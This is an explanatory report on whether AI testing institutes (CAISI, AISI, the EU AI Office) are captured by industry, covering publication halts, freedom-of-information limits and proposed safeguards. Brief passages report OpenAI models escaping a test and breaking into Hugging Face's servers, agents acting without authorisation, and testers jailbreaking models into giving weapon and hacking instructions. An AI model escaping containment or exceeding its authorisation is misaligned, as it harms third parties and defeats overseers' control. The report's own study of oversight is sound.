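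Industry influence may also have done the public some good. The administration disliked the word "safety" and could have closed the institute. MacKenzie attributes its survival partly to support from industry groups, lawmakers and the public. If that is right, the companies helped save a testing body whose work still benefits the public, though it may now be friendlier to industry than it was before.

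### The order to stop publishing

In May 2026 White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Companies influenced that order. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* relays reports that the White House postponed signing it under pressure from technology insiders. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model before release, some industry officials pushed for 14 days, and the president settled on 30.

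President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It made the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency responsible for classified measurements of models' cyber capabilities. A week later the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models for use inside the government.

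The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* drew on the Journal's report, so it isn't independent confirmation. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In her published remarks, she did not deny the order to CAISI.

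On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) supported the government's efforts to secure its systems and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He argued that open findings help researchers outside the government, and praised CAISI for comparing Chinese models with American ones and for exposing security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

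Chris Fall, CAISI's director, resigned in July after about three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure to MeriTalk. Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, had lasted only days. Mitchell reported that Arvind Raman, who ran NIST, would also become CAISI's acting director. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the department hoped to name a permanent director within weeks. Fall left six weeks after the reported order, but no reason was stated, so it is unclear whether he objected to the order, lost a bureaucratic fight or had other plans.

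The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing models in August. A month later it still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders couldn't tell whether the framework gave CAISI a role in the tests or whether companies had won further concessions in it.

### A new name and a new reporting line

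CAISI's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came from the president's term for AI. Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By the end of that month, NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017).

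The mission hardly changed this time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* mostly replaces "AI" with "SI" in the 2025 text. The centre is still industry's primary point of contact, and it must still test for the same risks and resist foreign regulation. It changed less in autumn 2026 than its new name suggests, and the White House made other changes without renaming it.

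The most important of these is the informal reporting line to the White House that two former officials described in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026). The centre officially remains part of the Commerce Department. It still had no permanent director, and the Associated Press found that it had stopped publishing its research.

Critics feared that the centre would now go easier on the industry, but others thought that staff who were closer to the president might get it more attention and money, which it could use given its small budget. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

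### Capture or political control?

At least one leading developer, OpenAI, opposed the weakening of CAISI. In the week before the Journal's report, it published a policy blueprint that called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing. OpenAI also talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. The June order benefited Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had wanted security to count for more in model testing. Some officials thought Cairncross's side simply wanted more control over the testing.

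OpenAI's support doesn't show that CAISI tested models rigorously, though. The company had worked with CAISI's staff since the Biden administration, and the alternative was a review by security agencies. Analysts told the Journal that companies might worry that national security officials would judge a model too risky and delay its release. A developer in that position would want to keep a civilian tester it knew, whether that tester was rigorous or lenient.

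People in the industry also wanted different things. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow innovation no matter who ran it. In July he argued that a push to restrict Chinese models mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competition. An investor in start-ups may want cheap models and few tests, while a leading developer may want government tests that small rivals can't easily pass. Anyone accusing "industry" of capturing CAISI would therefore need to specify which companies did it.

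In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center criticised the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" on AI. The shorter review period in the June order supports that criticism, but it is evidence about how the White House makes policy and doesn't explain why Cairncross wanted CAISI to be quiet.

On the public evidence, politicians controlled CAISI in 2026, and they seem to have done so against the wishes of at least one of its largest partners. The most direct evidence that could change this view would be a message from a company, sent before the order, asking officials to stop the reports. Drafts would also help, as they would in Brussels, though an official may have cut a passage simply because it explained how to carry out an attack.

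The choice of which findings to withhold would also help show the motive. If the White House released harsh findings about Anthropic during a dispute with the company but withheld similar findings about a competitor, the motive would most likely be political. If it withheld every finding that an American developer disliked and released the rest, industry influence would be more plausible, but a government that wanted American companies to beat Chinese ones might do the same without the companies asking.

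Officials reportedly ordered the publishing halt to last while they carried out the June order. The White House finished its framework in August, yet the Associated Press still found no publishing in November. The work under the order may have taken longer than the framework did, but this reason becomes less convincing as the halt continues.

### What CAISI has published

Some of CAISI's silence about American models predates the White House's reported order of June 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but the list of CAISI news on NIST's website, which runs to about June, shows only four evaluations of particular developers' models.

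The public share could be even lower. CAISI gave its total in a passage about its agreements with developers, so the figure may leave out the evaluations of DeepSeek, which has no such agreement. In that case, only two of the 40 or more would be public. CAISI may also have released reports missing from the list, for instance on the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but a few more would not change the proportion much.

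| Published | Developer | What CAISI, or its predecessor, made public |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Reports on two pre-deployment tests, carried out jointly with AISI |
| 25 September 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | A short notice that it had helped to find security issues, with the details left to the companies' own posts |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek (China) | An evaluation of several models |
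| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek (China) | An evaluation of V4 Pro |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai (China) | A 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 |

In its two publications of September 2025, released five days apart, CAISI reported the weaknesses it had found in DeepSeek's systems but left OpenAI and Anthropic to explain those it had found in theirs. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that the centre had worked with the two companies to identify security issues in their systems, and directed readers to the companies' blogs, which described the improvements made as a result. The title of the DeepSeek report, which Budd cites in his letter, ends with "Finds Shortcomings and Risks".

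Some of this difference has a good legal and practical reason. OpenAI and Anthropic give CAISI confidential access to unreleased models, and they would probably stop if it published everything it found. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI could test them without the company's permission and had no duty to keep its findings secret. Lutnick's mission for the centre also included looking for vulnerabilities in adversaries' systems.

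The reports on Chinese models are still commercially useful to American developers. Straight Arrow News reported that some Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that companies charge for), against about $4 for comparable American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, Chinese models' weekly share of American use had stayed above 30% since February, compared with an average of 11% the year before. A government report on the security flaws of a cheap Chinese model gives customers a reason to pay more for an American one, even if the report's writers thought only about national security.

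But CAISI has also published favourable findings about a Chinese model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release in June. It rated the model's general abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. NIST noted that the model may be more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against attempts to hijack or trick it, though users who run a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

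CAISI dated this assessment 8 July and NIST released it on 17 July, more than a month after the reported order to stop publishing. The halt therefore either had exceptions or took effect gradually, and one report isn't enough to tell which. But the report known to have come out after the order concerned a Chinese model, which suits both the administration's rivalry with China and the commercial interests of American developers.

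During the dispute over export restrictions in June, Anthropic said publicly that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Mitchell quotes the remark in her report on Fall's resignation. It may be accurate, but Anthropic had good reason to pass on praise while the government was restricting its models, and CAISI had published no assessment that readers could check it against. When an order stops a testing body from speaking publicly, companies can still give their own accounts of its tests.

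### What AISI has published

AISI has been much more willing to criticise American models. It has found safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The Indian Express reports that AISI's testers persuaded AI systems to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. They needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI has also reported on Mythos and on agents that acted without authorisation.

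These findings count against capture because a captured institute would be less likely to publish them. AISI already gives developers its results privately, and they try to fix the faults, so an institute that wanted only to please them would have had no need to publish. Publication gave journalists, customers and legislators something to use against the companies, and AISI went ahead even though it depended on those companies for access to their next models.

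Some published criticism does a company very little harm, however. Reporting a flaw that the developer has already fixed can make the developer look diligent. A finding that every leading model has weaknesses may alarm the public, but it gives customers no reason to leave one developer for another. An institute best shows its independence by publishing early results that name a company and describe a fault it hasn't fixed. AISI published its findings on Mythos early and named Anthropic, but the findings were more about what the model could do in an attack than about a fault that Anthropic had failed to fix.

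The larger difficulty is that AISI keeps some research private or shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Suppose an institute tests 20 models, finds serious faults in all of them and publishes reports on five. Even if those reports were honest, outsiders could not tell from them whether the institute had chosen the most important cases or the ones to which developers raised no objection. They would need to see the results for the other 15 models.

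Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of how to get weapon instructions out of a chatbot would help the people AISI is trying to stop. The New York Times agreed not to name the system that its reporters watched the testers defeat. But the risk of helping attackers is a better reason to withhold an attack's method than to withhold the fact that a test took place, or whether the developer fixed the fault before release. The public knows a good deal about what AISI's testers found, but little about how many results they kept back. It knows roughly how many tests CAISI has run, but very little about what it found in American models.

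## Public records and the limits of freedom of information

Some of the information that the institutes don't publish themselves appears in records that governments publish for other purposes. Anyone who wants more has to request it under a freedom of information law, but officials can lawfully withhold many of the documents that would settle an accusation of capture.

### Records that need no request

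British departments list ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually once a quarter. Each entry gives the date, the organisation and a few words about the purpose, but not what anyone asked for. The lists cover only ministers, their special advisers and the most senior officials. They would omit a call between an AISI researcher and a developer's safety team, though such a call could affect a test far more directly than a minister's meeting. The European Commission has required its managers to publish their meetings with lobbyists since January 2025. Its records therefore cover less senior staff in the AI Office, though not the specialists who would examine a model.

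Contract notices name the supplier and usually the price. They are useful for finding direct awards, such as the one to Mila, but no notice is needed when a company lets an institute test its model for free, because the company has not sold anything. Declarations of interests also have gaps. Ian Hogarth's register is unusually detailed but does not name the companies that the department considered irrelevant, and the published business appointments omit most junior staff.

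The British lobbying register covers consultants who lobby ministers or permanent secretaries for a client, but not companies' own employees. American lobbyists file quarterly reports listing the sums they spent and the institutions they contacted, but the reports don't identify which official they contacted or what they asked for. The EU's register gives annual spending. Germany's is more useful in one respect, because it contains some of the lobbyists' papers, including the unsigned one on the Code of Practice.

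Parliamentary questions can be direct, and ministers usually answer them within days or weeks. But a minister can decline to answer, as Kanishka Narayan did when asked which models AISI was testing.

### What the three laws allow

Freedom of information laws require officials to release a requested record unless they can justify keeping it secret. The British law covers AISI because it is part of a government department, but does not cover ARIA, the research agency that Matt Clifford chaired. Requests for CAISI's records go to NIST, and those for the AI Office's records go to the Commission.

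| | UK: Freedom of Information Act 2000 | US: Freedom of Information Act | EU: Regulation 1049/2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a first reply | 20 working days | 20 working days | 15 working days |
| Extension | A reasonable time to weigh the public interest, normally up to 20 more working days | 10 more working days in "unusual circumstances" | 15 more working days in exceptional cases |
| First appeal | Internal review | Appeal within the agency, with 20 working days for a decision | A second application to the same institution, with 15 working days for a reply and a possible 15 more |
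| Outside appeal | Information Commissioner, then a tribunal | Federal court | The EU's General Court, or the European Ombudsman, who cannot order disclosure |
| Commercial interests | Section 43 | Exemption 4 | Article 4(2) |
| Information given in confidence | Section 41 | Exemption 4, or Exemption 3 if another statute protects it | Article 4(2), read with the AI Act's own confidentiality rule |
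| National security | Sections 23 and 24 | Exemption 1 | Article 4(1) |
| Policy advice | Sections 35 and 36 | Exemption 5 | Article 4(3) |

A testing agreement could fall under several of these exemptions at once. In Britain most of them are qualified, so the department must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 23, which covers information from or about security bodies such as GCHQ, is absolute, so this test does not apply.

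Section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts information given in confidence, may protect less than a developer would expect. It covers only information that the government obtained from someone else, and the tribunal has held that the terms of a negotiated contract don't normally meet that test. Section 41 would probably keep a developer's description of its model secret, but it might not cover a clause that let the developer veto a report. To withhold that clause, the department would then have to argue that disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests.

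A 2019 Supreme Court ruling in a case about supermarkets' food stamp sales made it easier for American agencies to withhold commercial information. Before then, an agency generally had to show that disclosure would cause a company substantial competitive harm. Under the ruling, information is confidential if the company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government on an assurance of privacy, a test that information about unreleased models easily meets.

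A company gets further protection if it works with a federal laboratory under a CRADA. The CRADA statute allows the results of joint research to be kept confidential for five years, even from Freedom of Information Act requests, if they would have counted as confidential commercial information had they come from the company. A government scientist's finding about a model could therefore get the same protection as the developer's own data.

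Agencies withhold records of this kind under Exemption 3, which applies when another statute provides for secrecy. The Department of Justice lists the statutes that courts have accepted for this purpose. But for its testing agreements, CAISI would have to rely mainly on Exemption 4, unless the memoranda NIST announced in 2024 are also CRADAs.

The EU regulation applies no public interest test to its exceptions for public security and international relations, but an overriding public interest in disclosure can outweigh those protecting commercial interests and the purpose of investigations. EU courts let the Commission presume that the documents in a competition case are confidential without examining each one, and it may well claim the same presumption for its investigations of model providers. The Commission is also slow to handle access requests. In a 2023 special report to the European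 Parliament, the European Ombudsman found that these delays were systemic and amounted to maladministration.

All three systems generally let a company object before officials release its information. This is fair, because the company may know of a danger in releasing it that officials have missed. But it also lets a developer suspected of influencing an institute argue against releasing the evidence.

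### What requesters received

Within weeks of the American institute's announcement, Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, asked NIST for records about it. The request, dated 14 November 2023, covered the institute's charter, funding sources, staffing and legal basis, along with officials' emails. NIST acknowledged the request two days later and had until 13 December to reply. According to the group's *Complaint* (2024), NIST sent nothing further, and the group sued on 10 January.

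A related request to the Commerce Department was for the emails of anyone who supervised the new AI rules. The department replied that it needed a name or job title before it could search. An outsider trying to find out who runs a new programme may not know either.

A narrower request, which the journalist Todd Feathers made to NIST in April 2024, was more successful. He asked for the agendas and minutes of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, whose members sign CRADAs. His published correspondence, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers, 2024), shows that NIST sent documents with an interim response and later completed the request. Some of the consortium's records can evidently be released even though its members sign CRADAs.

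Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for the institute's communications with consortium members. The request covered only messages from the Biden years that contained terms such as "misinformation" or "harmful bias". The group suspected the government of using AI policy to restrict speech, so it was looking for government pressure on companies rather than company pressure on the government.

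British authorities often refuse requests because answering them would cost too much. On 9 September 2025 someone asked the Department for Culture, Media and Sport for all its current and former agreements with 14 named organisations, including Anthropic, Palantir and Faculty. In *FOI2025/08916* (2025), the department refused on 3 October, within the deadline, saying that checking every contract and supplier would cost more than £600, the legal limit for central government. It suggested asking about two or three suppliers instead. The refusal does not show whether the department had any agreement with Anthropic.

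Ofcom, the communications regulator, refused a similar request on the last permissible day. The requester had asked 13 questions about Ofcom's communications with AI companies over two years. In *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom confirmed that it had met several such companies, but estimated that a full answer would exceed the 18-hour limit that applies to it.

Neither body oversees AISI, but their replies show a difficulty that anyone investigating the institute would face. Someone who doesn't know which documents exist has to ask a broad question, and broad questions exceed the cost limit. Freedom of information therefore works best for people who already know roughly what they are looking for. When the consultancy Valliance asked DSIT specifically about trials under the OpenAI memorandum, it got a clear answer, reported by UKTN, that there had been none.

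The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department for most of its existence, has also refused requests about its minister's use of a company's product. In March 2025 New Scientist revealed how Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had used ChatGPT for policy advice. DSIT refused at least two later requests from others for officials' or ministers' chatbot records, listed in its *FOI2025-00257* (2025) and *FOI2025-00262* (2025). The second gives a reply date of 10 May on a page published on 10 April, presumably an error.

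The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also refused to extract information from an export of the minister's ChatGPT history, saying the work would take more than 24 hours. It treated a request for internal messages that linked to the New Scientist article as too burdensome under section 14, the provision on vexatious requests.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has mostly supported DSIT in two recent cases. In one, a requester asked for records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment by Amazon Web Services, which also backs AISI's Alignment Project. DSIT released part of the material, and the ICO's 5 December decision, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), allowed it to withhold the rest to protect commercial interests and the conduct of public affairs.

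The other case concerned the 2024 general election. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), dated 11 November, upheld the department's use of the national security exemption. While the Commissioner was investigating, however, DSIT released some information it had previously refused. An appeal can therefore produce documents even when the requester formally loses.

### The lawsuit over the White House framework

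In October 2026 the White House refused a records request from the non-profit Protect Democracy. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), sent to four federal bodies on 7 August, the group had asked for the government's new framework for reviewing AI models before release, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. It had also asked for similar details about GOLD EAGLE, a joint government and industry clearinghouse for cybersecurity flaws. The group was concerned that companies' political donations might influence how the government treated their models.

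Protect Democracy wanted an expedited reply, and the law gives an agency ten days to decide whether to grant one. In *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), the group's lawyer describes what happened:

- The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment, and asked her to paste the text into an email.
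- The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau had not acknowledged the request by 1 September.

The group sued that day, before the ordinary deadline of 20 working days had passed, because no agency had ruled on its request for expedited processing. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the framework amounts to a secret system of regulation that the government has shown only to selected AI companies. A week later, organisations from the left and right jointly asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

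In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The government still refused to release anything, despite having reached an agreement with the group that month, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

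| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, another statute, and privileged advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, another statute, and confidential commercial information |

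The claim of national security appears to conflict with what a White House official said in August. Protect Democracy quotes the official as conceding that the framework was unclassified but refusing to "broadcast" it. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, so the government may have classified the document later, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

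The index still adds to the public evidence about who controls access to new models. The 28 messages told AI companies which "trusted partners" the government had cleared to use a model before release. This supports CNBC's report that the administration was approving the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic left AISI out of Mythos 5.1 during the period the messages cover, but the index doesn't show whether any of the messages mention AISI.

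The government withheld the messages partly on the grounds that it had drawn up the partner lists from companies' confidential customer lists. The companies therefore supplied the names from which the government chose. Outsiders can't tell whether officials rejected any names, or whether they accepted some developers' names more often than others'.

A request for CAISI's testing agreements, which this lawsuit does not concern, might fare differently. NIST handles such requests, and it gave Feathers the consortium's documents. But the public may lose this route if the administration moves CAISI officials to the White House, where access to their future records might depend on which office employed them. The two White House offices that Protect Democracy sued are agencies under the Act, but courts have held that the president's closest advisers are not.

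### One British request, step by step

Suppose a journalist had asked DSIT in January 2026 for AISI's testing agreement with Anthropic, and the department had taken the full time the law allows to reply.

| Date | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | The request arrives | |
| 2 February | DSIT says it needs longer to weigh the public interest | 20 working days |
| 2 March | DSIT refuses, citing commercial interests and national security | Normally up to 20 more working days |
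| 3 March | The journalist asks for an internal review | |
| 31 March | The review upholds the refusal | No statutory deadline; 20 working days is the usual target |
| 1 April | The journalist complains to the Information Commissioner | |
| 1 October | The Commissioner sides with DSIT | No statutory deadline; six months assumed |
| 29 October | The journalist appeals to the First-tier Tribunal | 28 days |
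| 29 April 2027 | The tribunal orders disclosure | No statutory deadline; six months assumed |

The process takes almost 16 months, or longer if either side appeals to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law. The two six-month periods are illustrative, and a complicated case could exceed both. The early steps can also take longer. For example, Ofcom allows up to 40 working days for an exceptional internal review.

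Anthropic's models changed much faster. Mythos 5 was out by 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department's directive led to its suspension, and IT Pro was reporting on Mythos 5.1 in September. About twelve weeks separated the two releases. The journalist in the example would have needed that long to reach the end of the internal review. While the Commissioner considered the complaint, Anthropic would have announced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The whole process, up to the tribunal's decision, would have taken between five and six times as long as the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

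A report on one model's weaknesses would lose most of its value during such a delay, but an agreement would stay relevant for longer because its terms may govern every later test. The tribunal would mainly consider whether DSIT was right to refuse in March 2026, so the journalist might get a quicker answer by making a new request once the information was less commercially sensitive.

Requesters can get to court faster in the United States than in Britain. Protect Democracy sued 25 days after making its request and got a complete but unhelpful answer 59 days later. The lawsuit also produced an index of the withheld documents, which a British refusal does not normally include. But OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models in those twelve weeks, and the group had warned in its complaint that such releases would make information about the framework out of date within weeks.

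### The case for confidentiality

Disclosing more could help attackers, and AISI also has to consider whether companies would keep cooperating. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. If the companies thought a rival or an attacker could get the results through a freedom of information request, they would probably share less.

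Secrecy can also protect investors and officials. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, two leading AI companies are reportedly preparing to go public. An unconfirmed finding about one of their models could move the share price and cost investors money, even if a later test disproved it. Officials need to be able to tell a minister that a model is dangerous, or that a colleague's test was poor, without writing every note as if it will be published.

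These are strong reasons to withhold a method of attack, a model's design or a preliminary result, but much weaker reasons to withhold the terms of an agreement. An attacker learns little from knowing how many days a tester gets, whether a developer may comment on a draft, or how either side can withdraw. American law requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government maintained that none of its 60 pages, including the seven pages of the framework itself, contained such a part.

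Companies have sometimes disclosed more than this. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About six weeks later OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. El-Mallawany also cites an essay in which Jake Taylor, whom she describes as CAISI's founding director, argues that the benefits of trusted, independent testing standards outweigh any risk from disclosing them. But OpenAI could choose what to reveal, and a developer that knew a court might later order disclosure could be less frank with a government tester.

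### How missing records mislead

A refusal to release records is evidence of capture only if officials are more likely to refuse when they have something to hide. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a testing agreement lets the developer veto reports. If the department would refuse to release 95% of agreements with such a clause and 90% of those without one, a refusal should raise the reader's estimate only to about 21%. People who already suspect capture tend to treat a refusal as an admission, even though it is almost no evidence when a department refuses nearly every request.

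Secrecy becomes suspicious when it departs from a department's usual practice. If DSIT published its agreements with four developers but withheld its agreement with a fifth, people would have good reason to ask what was different about it.

An empty search does not prove innocence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a veto clause exists, and a typical investigation would have only a one in ten chance of finding it if it did. If the investigation finds nothing, the reader should still put the chance at about 18%. Much of the evidence about AISI is of this kind. No public record shows that it softened a finding to please a company, but softening might leave only a changed sentence in a draft, which the law would allow officials to withhold.

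Requesters also choose search terms that reflect their own suspicions. Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked for NIST officials' emails that mentioned Barack Obama or the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. Alliance Defending Freedom asked for messages about misinformation and bias. Neither set of terms was likely to find an official asking OpenAI for a job, so the two groups could read thousands of NIST's emails and learn a lot about campaigners and censorship but very little about capture by AI companies.

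Comparisons between the three bodies are similarly biased, because the British government publishes more about some of its people, including Hogarth's shares and the conditions on Daisy McGregor's move to Anthropic. The AI Office has published nothing as detailed about its officials' interests. A count of known conflicts would therefore make AISI look worse than the AI Office even if both had the same number.

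## Safeguards and what they would cost

Some safeguards that MPs, campaigners and evaluators have proposed would need a new law and a new regulator, while others would need only a decision by a department that already holds the relevant documents. These simpler measures would mostly let outsiders see what companies and officials have agreed, which would also help show whether a new law and regulator are necessary.

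### Publishing the testing agreements

The British and American governments could publish their institutes' agreements with developers after removing trade secrets and security details. Readers could then see, for instance, whether a developer can block a report. Companies would keep whatever power the agreements give them over access and results, but they would have to defend it in public.

Private evaluators have already published terms of this kind. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for safety risks, work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions Apollo announced. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish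 it independently. Critics attacked the restrictions within days, which was possible only because Apollo had disclosed them. METR, another evaluator, has asked developers to be open about access limits and redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. No comparable account of AISI's or CAISI's terms is public.

Publishing AISI's agreements with developers would take some lawyers' time. Companies might also bargain harder, because a developer that gave AISI a month with a new model would expect other governments to ask for the same. Publishing only a blank standard agreement would avoid part of that problem, but it would hide any special terms a company had negotiated.

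### A register of interests and recusals

AISI could extend the kind of register that covers its chair, Ian Hogarth, to everyone who tests models or edits reports. Each entry would list the person's recent employers, shares in AI companies and any tests they stood aside from. This would expose financial conflicts. It would also show how many testers came from the same few developers, though that is only a rough indication of cultural capture.

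Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that private evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The public profiles of AISI's senior researchers don't show whether they would meet that standard.

Privacy is the main objection. People who test whether a model will help build a biological weapon may not want their names on a government website. AISI could list junior staff by role and publish names only for senior officials. If each of its 100 or so technical staff spent two hours a year on the form, and an official spent another two hours checking each one, the work would take 400 hours a year, or about a quarter of a full-time job.

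### A fixed date for results

A publication rule would stop developers and politicians from deciding, case by case, which findings the public sees. For example, the institute might have to report, within 30 days of a model's release, which version it tested, for how long, whether it found serious faults and whether the developer had fixed them. It could withhold attack methods and delay describing unfixed faults.

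Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible but did not propose a deadline. METR has asked developers to let it publish its assessments promptly. Britain already has a rule like this for economic forecasts, which the Office for Budget Responsibility must publish at least twice a year, regardless of the chancellor's opinion of them.

While testing remains voluntary, an institute could lose some access under the rule, because a developer that expected bad publicity could refuse the test. AISI could start by publishing only a list of models and dates, which companies would find harder to oppose. The list would still show which developers had stopped submitting models. In the United States, the rule would probably have to be a statute, because White House officials reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing just by telling it to stop.

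### Longer cooling-off periods

After Matt Clifford joined Anthropic, the campaigner Tom Darling called for a legally required wait before such moves. A longer wait would make company jobs less tempting to serving officials and give their inside knowledge time to go out of date. All three governments already have some restrictions on former officials, so the question is how much stricter these could be before good candidates stopped applying.

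The pay gap makes this a serious problem. A researcher who gives up a $1 million salary for two years at $120,000, the top of the EU AI Office's advertised range, loses $1.76 million. If a new rule then made the researcher wait another year on public pay, the loss would rise to $2.64 million.

The cost to the government would be much smaller. If 20 of AISI's technical staff left for developers each year and the government paid each of them £100,000 to wait twelve months before starting, it would spend £2 million a year, about 3% of the institute's annual budget. The bigger drawback would be that the waiting period would deter some people from applying to AISI.

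Officials seem to care about even mild restrictions. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' study of American lobbying bans suggests that a restriction can improve an agency's work while making its jobs less attractive.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. A long ban on everyone who leaves would put that recruitment at risk, so AISI has more to lose than most agencies. The gain would be modest, because a tester who returns to safety research takes little political influence along. Longer lobbying bans would make more sense for policy officials, whom companies hire in large part for their contacts. Testers could instead stop evaluating a company's models as soon as they begin discussing a job there.

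### Independence and secure money

A statute could give an institute's director a fixed term and the final word on its findings, which would stop companies from influencing the institute through ministers or the White House. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes such posts will go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. An independent centre might miss out on the attention and money that closeness to the president could bring.

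Secure funding would protect an institute from a minister who disliked its reports. Guaranteeing AISI's current £66 million a year for five years would commit £330 million, but it would add nothing to public spending if the government planned to keep the institute anyway. CAISI would need new money. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, so matching AISI would cost roughly $70 million more a year.

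The government could also stop taking developers' money for the Alignment Project, AISI's research fund. Replacing OpenAI's £5.6 million would take less than 5% of the extra £120 million in the 2026 budget. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would go further and keep AISI out of research funding altogether, because they worry about overstretching its technical staff.

A levy on developers would spare taxpayers the expense, and if the law fixed the rate, no company could threaten to withhold its share. But companies that pay for a regulator tend to expect a say in how it spends the money.

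### A legal duty to submit models

Companies can put pressure on AISI most directly by withholding a model, and only a law could stop them. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a legal power to prevent this among ten gaps in British AI safeguards. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises AISI's achievements through voluntary cooperation but warns that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

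A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and block a release. Developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds, and each judges whether its own models meet them.

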